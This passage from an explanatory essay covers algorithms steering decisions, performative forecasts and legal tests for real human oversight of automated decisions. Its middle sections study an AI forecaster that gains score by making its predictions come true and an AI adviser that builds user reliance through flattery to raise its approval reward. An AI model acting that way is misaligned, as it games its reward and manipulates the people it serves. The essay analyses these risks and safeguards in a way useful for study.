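Suppose he does find out, and he wants easier lending than the algorithm's designers do. He can then work back from each distorted figure to the true one and apply his own preference. If the algorithm exaggerates further, he corrects further. Xu and Dean show that when each side responds as well as it can to the other, he can learn only which interval contains the true figure. For example, suppose all true figures from 0 to 1 are equally likely and he always wants a decision 0.05 higher than the designers do. At best, he can learn whether the figure is below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87. If the gap is 0.25, he can learn nothing from the algorithm.

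The manager is therefore protected if he knows about the steering, but he loses most of the information. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also knew about the steering, but this didn't protect her. The prosecutor could not change his report after seeing the result, so she had good reason to believe it.

Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and that the person has no private information. In practice, an algorithm's influence can be much weaker. Xu and Dean cite two studies in which risk scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions about detention and sentencing. Those tools were not built to steer judges, so the studies show only that providing a risk score is not enough to control a judge's decision.

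### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences what it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. When a traffic service forecasts an empty road, drivers take that road and fill it. In medicine, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it.

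In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions would always invalidate a published economic forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that this need not happen. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. But there may be several such forecasts, and they can lead to very different outcomes.

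Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with an invented bank. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and customers read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

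Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all exactly right once published, because f(p) equals p at those points. If the newspaper publishes 10% for each of 100 such banks, about ten suffer a run, and if it publishes 90%, about 90 do. The AI is perfectly calibrated in both cases, although the higher forecast causes about 80 more runs. An auditor who looked only at forecasts and outcomes could not tell that the AI had any effect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions of this kind are always achievable, but warns that they are not always desirable.

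A customer who withdraws her money after a forecast of 90% has accurate information and makes a sensible decision. Yet she and nearly every other customer would have been better off if the newspaper had published 10%. This is a problem for the argument that more accurate predictions give people more control by bringing outcomes closer to their goals, because that argument assumes the prediction does not affect the outcome.

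Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. A reward for accuracy can encourage both. The table applies the quadratic score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy with a maximum of 1, to the invented bank. When a forecast cannot affect the outcome, an honest forecast gets the highest score on average.

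| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that takes its own influence into account gets the best score by forecasting a bank run with certainty, because the forecast makes a run nearly certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate and very bad for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast is generally not exactly accurate.

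An AI that learns only from historical data may never take its own influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that adjust forecasts to match outcomes without rewarding the AI for changing those outcomes. But such methods don't guarantee a good result, because the outcome can depend on the starting forecast even when nobody steers it. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the latest actual chance of a bank run, any starting forecast below 60% will move towards 10%, and any above 60% towards 90%.

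To find out whether predictions affect outcomes, someone has to compare cases where predictions are shared with cases where they are withheld. The newspaper could publish forecasts for a random half of the banks. A hospital could hide a risk score from doctors for some patients, but it would need a very good reason to withhold a warning that might save a life.

### An adviser that gains from reliance

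Unlike a newspaper forecast, which affects many readers at once, an AI assistant may advise the same person for years. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how that relationship can change. The paper tests an old idea in AI safety that an AI limited to answering questions is safe because people are free to ignore it.

Reliance, written ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

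ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε slows this growth as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, 100 such messages raise reliance from zero to 63%. If reliance fades at half the rate at which messages build it, it settles at two-thirds. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not find the way herself.

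Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee by her own choices, whatever the AI advises. Suppose she can do a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy one worth nothing, and would always choose the hard one on her own. If her reliance on the AI is 30%, an AI that recommends the easy task can make her do it 30% of the time, so she can guarantee only 0.7 per round. Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what she can guarantee, as long as the AI can recommend any action she could take on her own.

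If a kind AI always recommends the hard task, she gets the full value of 1, but she is still guaranteed only 0.7. She still gets what she wants, but by Oberman's standard she has lost power because she depends on the AI staying kind. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

In the model, the AI's reward is the user's approval, and users approve of its answers more when they rely on it more. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the user. In Oberman's main example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by at most 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before.

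In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round adds at most 0.097 to the AI's reward over the other 14, which is less than the reward the AI loses by sending it. With 16 rounds the message adds 0.102, so the AI's best strategy includes building reliance. If the relationship never ends, the AI keeps building reliance until it reaches about 47%. If each round counts only 1% less than the one before, the AI continues until about 90%. The reward is the same in all these cases, and only the length of the relationship and the weight of later rounds differ. The 16-round threshold is based on invented numbers, so it doesn't show how long a real conversation can safely be.

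Testing the AI before release doesn't solve this problem. At that point the user relies on it very little, so no single message can steer them much. As reliance grows, each later message can still look harmless by itself.

Oberman examines two safeguards that partly work. One is a cap on reliance that the AI cannot change. With a cap of 20%, the person choosing between tasks can guarantee at least 0.8 per round. But the AI still gains from building reliance up to the cap, and the cap doesn't undo past harm. If bad advice can cause irreversible harm, such as a financial loss, someone who follows only 5% of it still has a 92% chance of suffering that harm within 50 rounds.

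The other safeguard is to reset reliance regularly. In the main example, a reset after every 15 rounds or fewer removes the AI's incentive to build reliance. Resets don't limit how much reliance could grow within a session if some messages have a strong effect, and they don't reverse earlier harm. Erasing an assistant's memory may leave its user just as trusting as before. Both safeguards have drawbacks, because a cap also limits helpful advice and a reset discards useful knowledge about the user.

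The model leaves out changes in what people want and loss of skill, which would reduce what people can do alone even if no AI gained from it. It also assumes that people either follow the advice or ignore it, but a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model overstates the loss for someone who reasons from the advice in this way.

The model also omits any effect of the advice's quality on reliance, and this omission matters more for highly accurate predictions. Reliance grows through messages that build it, whether the advice is good or bad, so the model treats warranted deference the same as reliance built by flattery. Both reduce what a doctor can guarantee if the system turns bad, but a doctor who checks the system's record might find out when to stop relying on it.

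Oberman calls the reliance equation a caricature and proves results about it without fitting it to people's behaviour. As evidence that the incentive exists, he cites research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. The incentive also depends on what training rewards. If a sepsis predictor is rewarded only for matching later diagnoses, a doctor's approval doesn't increase its reward, but influencing those diagnoses could.

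### From one person to whole institutions

A cap on reliance works only if someone outside the relationship enforces it. Oberman notes that the people who would enforce it also use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) addresses this larger problem, arguing that people could lose influence over whole societies without any AI seizing power or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

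Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which AI would replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. An employer who needs workers has to consider what they want, but has less reason to once AI does the work. In culture, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and some of it might exploit their weaknesses. In politics, governments could come to rely on AI that runs the state effectively but leaves citizens little say. Changes in each area would reinforce those in the others, until institutions no longer served human interests and people could not reverse the process. To prevent this, they call for more research, regulation and international coordination.

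Their argument is about where current trends and incentives could lead, and it is neither a proof nor a measurement. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. In the scenario, feedback only makes matters worse, whereas people who lose jobs or influence may organise, refuse to use AI or demand new laws. Jedlička also thinks that people will react to what they expect from AI, much as customers can cause a bank run by expecting one. Serious social conflict could therefore begin before the most advanced systems exist.

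If Jedlička is right about expectations, a warning of disempowerment is itself a performative prediction and could prevent what it forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues evidently hope for this, since they ask people to act. But Jedlička's historical comparisons mainly illustrate possible mechanisms, and the comparisons don't show that people would resist in time or succeed. One of the mechanisms, lock-in, could even make an early loss of influence harder to reverse.

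Whether people oppose a loss depends largely on whether they notice it. Opposition seems likely when workers lose their jobs, but less likely when officials gradually stop making up their own minds while still signing every decision.

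## Legal tests for real human involvement

Rules on automated decisions often stop applying once a person takes part, which is a problem when officials sign every decision without making up their own minds. A bank could escape the rules by paying someone to click "approve" if any signature counted as taking part. But if no amount of human work counted, the rules would cover even a judge who glanced at a risk score and then spent a week on the case. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much a person must contribute and who has to prove it.

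### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed only if a contract requires it, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, people can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

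According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the word "solely" in Article 22 worried lawyers for years. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the lenders made the decisions.

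In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law exempts credit scoring.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for the ruling. The first was the German court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second was that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, but OQ could not have claimed it from SCHUFA, and a lender can hardly explain a calculation it has never seen. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated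 individual decisions* points out that the ruling therefore puts duties on the agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 now works as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under this test, a loan officer's training, time and formal right to refuse matter only if they change how strongly the outcome depends on the score.

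### When drawing strongly on a score is reasonable

Under SCHUFA, a score counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that has checked a score's record and found it far more accurate than its own staff has good reason to follow it nearly every time, which amounts to drawing strongly on it. A more accurate score is therefore more likely to count as the decision, and having good reason to follow it is no defence.

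That is reasonable because Article 22 exists to protect the person whom the decision affects, not to punish poor judgment. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants because of a score, and 980 of the refusals are correct. The bank may be right to rely on the score, but each of the other 20 applicants still needs someone to find out what went wrong, such as a debt that belongs to a person with the same name. A loan officer who always follows the score won't find the mistake, so the applicants are right to treat the score as the decision.

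In SCHUFA, "almost all cases" was enough, but the court set no percentage, and frequent agreement between a person's decisions and a score doesn't prove that the score influenced those decisions. Suppose a loan officer who never sees the score is right 90% of the time, and the score is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree in about 88% of cases, even though the score has no influence on her decisions.

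A rule based on agreement alone would also encourage lenders to reverse some scores for show, and most of those reversals would replace correct answers with wrong ones. To avoid both problems, a regulator has to know what the person did before agreeing.

### Authority, competence and time

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

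The Act also allows most significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. So in Britain the test mostly determines which rights a person has after a decision, and less often whether the company could automate it.

The Dutch data protection authority published more detailed, practical criteria for consultation in March 2025. They cover the people who review decisions, the technology and its design, the working process and the organisation's governance. Under these criteria, a reviewer needs enough knowledge and time, the authority to depart from the algorithm's result, and access to relevant facts that the algorithm did not use. Time is among the easier conditions to audit. For example, a recruiter who has to review 200 applications in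 an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

In a September 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safe. It said effective oversight requires the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A recruiter could meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth because her bonus depends on clearing the queue.

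California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, use a shorter list of conditions. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a tool if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

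These tests are fairer than the test in SCHUFA to someone who follows an accurate system for good reasons, since they don't treat her agreement as evidence that she wasn't really involved. But they mostly check whether she was able to disagree. The Ohio State study of nurses and nursing students showed that people who are free to disagree can still follow bad predictions, so a person can meet every condition on California's list and still have automation bias.

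### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human involvement, so having a person involved doesn't take a system outside the rule. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess creditworthiness.

The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of possible automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage,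 two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Training and instructions have done little to prevent automation bias, so making people aware of it is a modest safeguard. A provider might meet much of Article 14 with clear documentation, a warning and a working stop button, even if the recruiters using its product never reject a ranking. The article does ensure that recruiters can object if they want to, which they may not be able to do with badly designed software.

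Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in deciding who must prove what. Its new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the change as a move from an anti-discrimination framework to narrower transparency requirements. The law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and several other areas if an automated tool's output "materially influences" them. The output must be more than a minor ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

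In August 2026, the attorney general proposed a way to establish this in practice. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a score, ranking, prediction or similar output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if three things are true:

- It concerns the individual whom the decision is about.
- The decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or the tool uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees.
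- It is consistent with the outcome.

The proposal offered two standards for rebutting the presumption. Under the first, the organisation had to show that the output was trivial or unused. An employer could show, for example, that the recruiter never saw the score, or recorded her own judgment before it was available to her. Under the second, the organisation only had to show that the output was less than a substantial factor. An employer could do this by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that she had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis.

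The first standard comes closer to testing whether the score changed her mind. The second is easier to meet, because she can read the score first and the rest of the file afterwards. The score may then anchor her reading of the file without her or anyone else noticing.

The attorney general's October draft adopted the second standard. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool would trigger it, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber's *Colorado ADMT Comments* argued that the test should be whether people have the practical ability and authority to override the tool, even if they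 rarely do.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't show causation, since the loan officer agrees with a score 88% of the time without seeing it. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer can record what the recruiter read and how long she took, while a rejected applicant can't find out. The Chamber's alternative has a worse flaw if employers can meet it by documenting a power to override, because it would then treat formal authority as real authority.

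The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, which presumes that an output influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the output before or during the decision. Evidence to rebut this presumption now includes whether the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. It also includes a decision that went against the output.

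In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it if he has evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he just hires the top name on a ranked list.

If a tool is covered, the employer must explain its role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules also set out when companies can refuse such a request. Unlike routine approval, a review without AI protects her by requiring the reviewer to form an opinion independent of the ranking. The review could still be less accurate than the ranking, so it helps mainly when she can point to something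 the tool missed.

The practical effect of these provisions is uncertain. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

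The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly also leaves a gap by excluding tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job could lead to her rejection as surely as a low score, and the recruiter would not know that the job had been left out.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms effectively apply to all these tests. His 2022 critique draws on a survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found two flaws in them:

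1. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require of them. They judge algorithms' advice poorly and often fail to correct its errors.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because an official will check it, and then blame the official when it does harm.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

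Suppose an agency runs such a trial, giving its officials 500 cases from a screening tool, 50 of them with planted errors. The officials catch 15 of the errors (30%) and wrongly reverse nine of the 450 correct results (2%). If the tool is 98% accurate in ordinary use, then at these rates the officials would fix six errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 20 new ones. Under Green's proposal, the agency could no longer cite their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, drop the tool, or admit that the tool makes the decisions and offer people a proper appeal.

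One reply is that the evidence comes largely from badly designed oversight. Many experiments gave people little time, little information about the system's weaknesses and no reason to expect errors. The Dutch criteria try to improve these conditions. But better conditions have not reliably helped, since explanations, training and having people make their own judgment first each helped less than hoped in at least one of the experiments on automation bias. The reply is still a good reason to test better designs, as Green wants agencies to do.

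Oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A rejected applicant may want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the decision, even if that person is no better than the algorithm at predicting who will do the job well. Green's evidence about errors doesn't refute this, but it does suggest letting her appeal to a person who has time to listen, which an official who approves 200 cases a day does not.

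The most practical objection is that demanding proof in advance could delay good tools while worse human decisions continue. Nobody requires unaided officials to prove that they decide well. An agency could answer this objection by testing the algorithm against its officials and publishing both results. If the algorithm is much better, the agency can justify using it on that basis, without pretending that officials catch the algorithm's mistakes.

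The legal scholar Johann Laux, writing about the AI Act in 2023, takes a middle position. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that guard against both, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve.

### A recruiter with a 98% accurate ranking

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and an employer interviews those above a cut-off. A careful panel would agree with the software about 980 of the 1,000. Two recruiters each process such a list and depart from the ranking ten times. One approves the list apart from ten changes she makes on a whim. The other reads every application and writes down her own view before she sees the ranking.

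If the careful recruiter would be right 90% of the time working alone, and her errors are independent of the software's, she disagrees with it about 116 applicants. The software is right about 98 of them, so she has good reason to defer to it in most cases, and does so in 106. Her log then looks the same as her colleague's, with 990 of 1,000 decisions matching the ranking.

The table shows how each test would probably treat them, as if all the tests applied to the same employer.

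| Test | What it depends on | Who has to show it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome draws on the ranking | Employer, and perhaps the software's maker | Automated for both |
| UK Act | Meaningful involvement, including the role of profiling | Employer | Arguable for the careful recruiter, automated for the hasty one |
| Dutch criteria | Authority, knowledge, time, information and process | Employer | Only the careful recruiter passes |
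| European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions | Means, information, freedom and intentions | Organisation using the system | Only the careful recruiter passes |
| California | Understanding, analysis and authority | Employer | Only the careful recruiter takes the tool outside the rules |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design allows effective oversight | Software's maker | The same for both |
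| Colorado | Whether she saw the ranking, then what else she reviewed | Employer | Presumption for both, and only the careful recruiter can try to rebut it |
| Green's proposal | Whether tests show that oversight works | Public agency, before adoption | Depends on the tests |

The careful recruiter's notes are her best evidence in Colorado, but they also count against her. They show that her own reading supported the outcome for the 884 applicants on whom she and the software agreed, but that she disagreed with the ranking on another 106 and followed it instead. Under the second standard in the August proposal, the employer would struggle to show that those 106 outcomes were consistent with the other information she reviewed.

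The ranking determined the outcome in those 106 cases, though she did nothing wrong by following good evidence, and in most of them she avoided a mistake. A Colorado applicant who lost an interview because of the ranking would have a strong claim to an explanation and a review without AI. Under California's test, the same careful reading could exempt all 1,000 decisions from the rules, including the 106 in which it made no difference.
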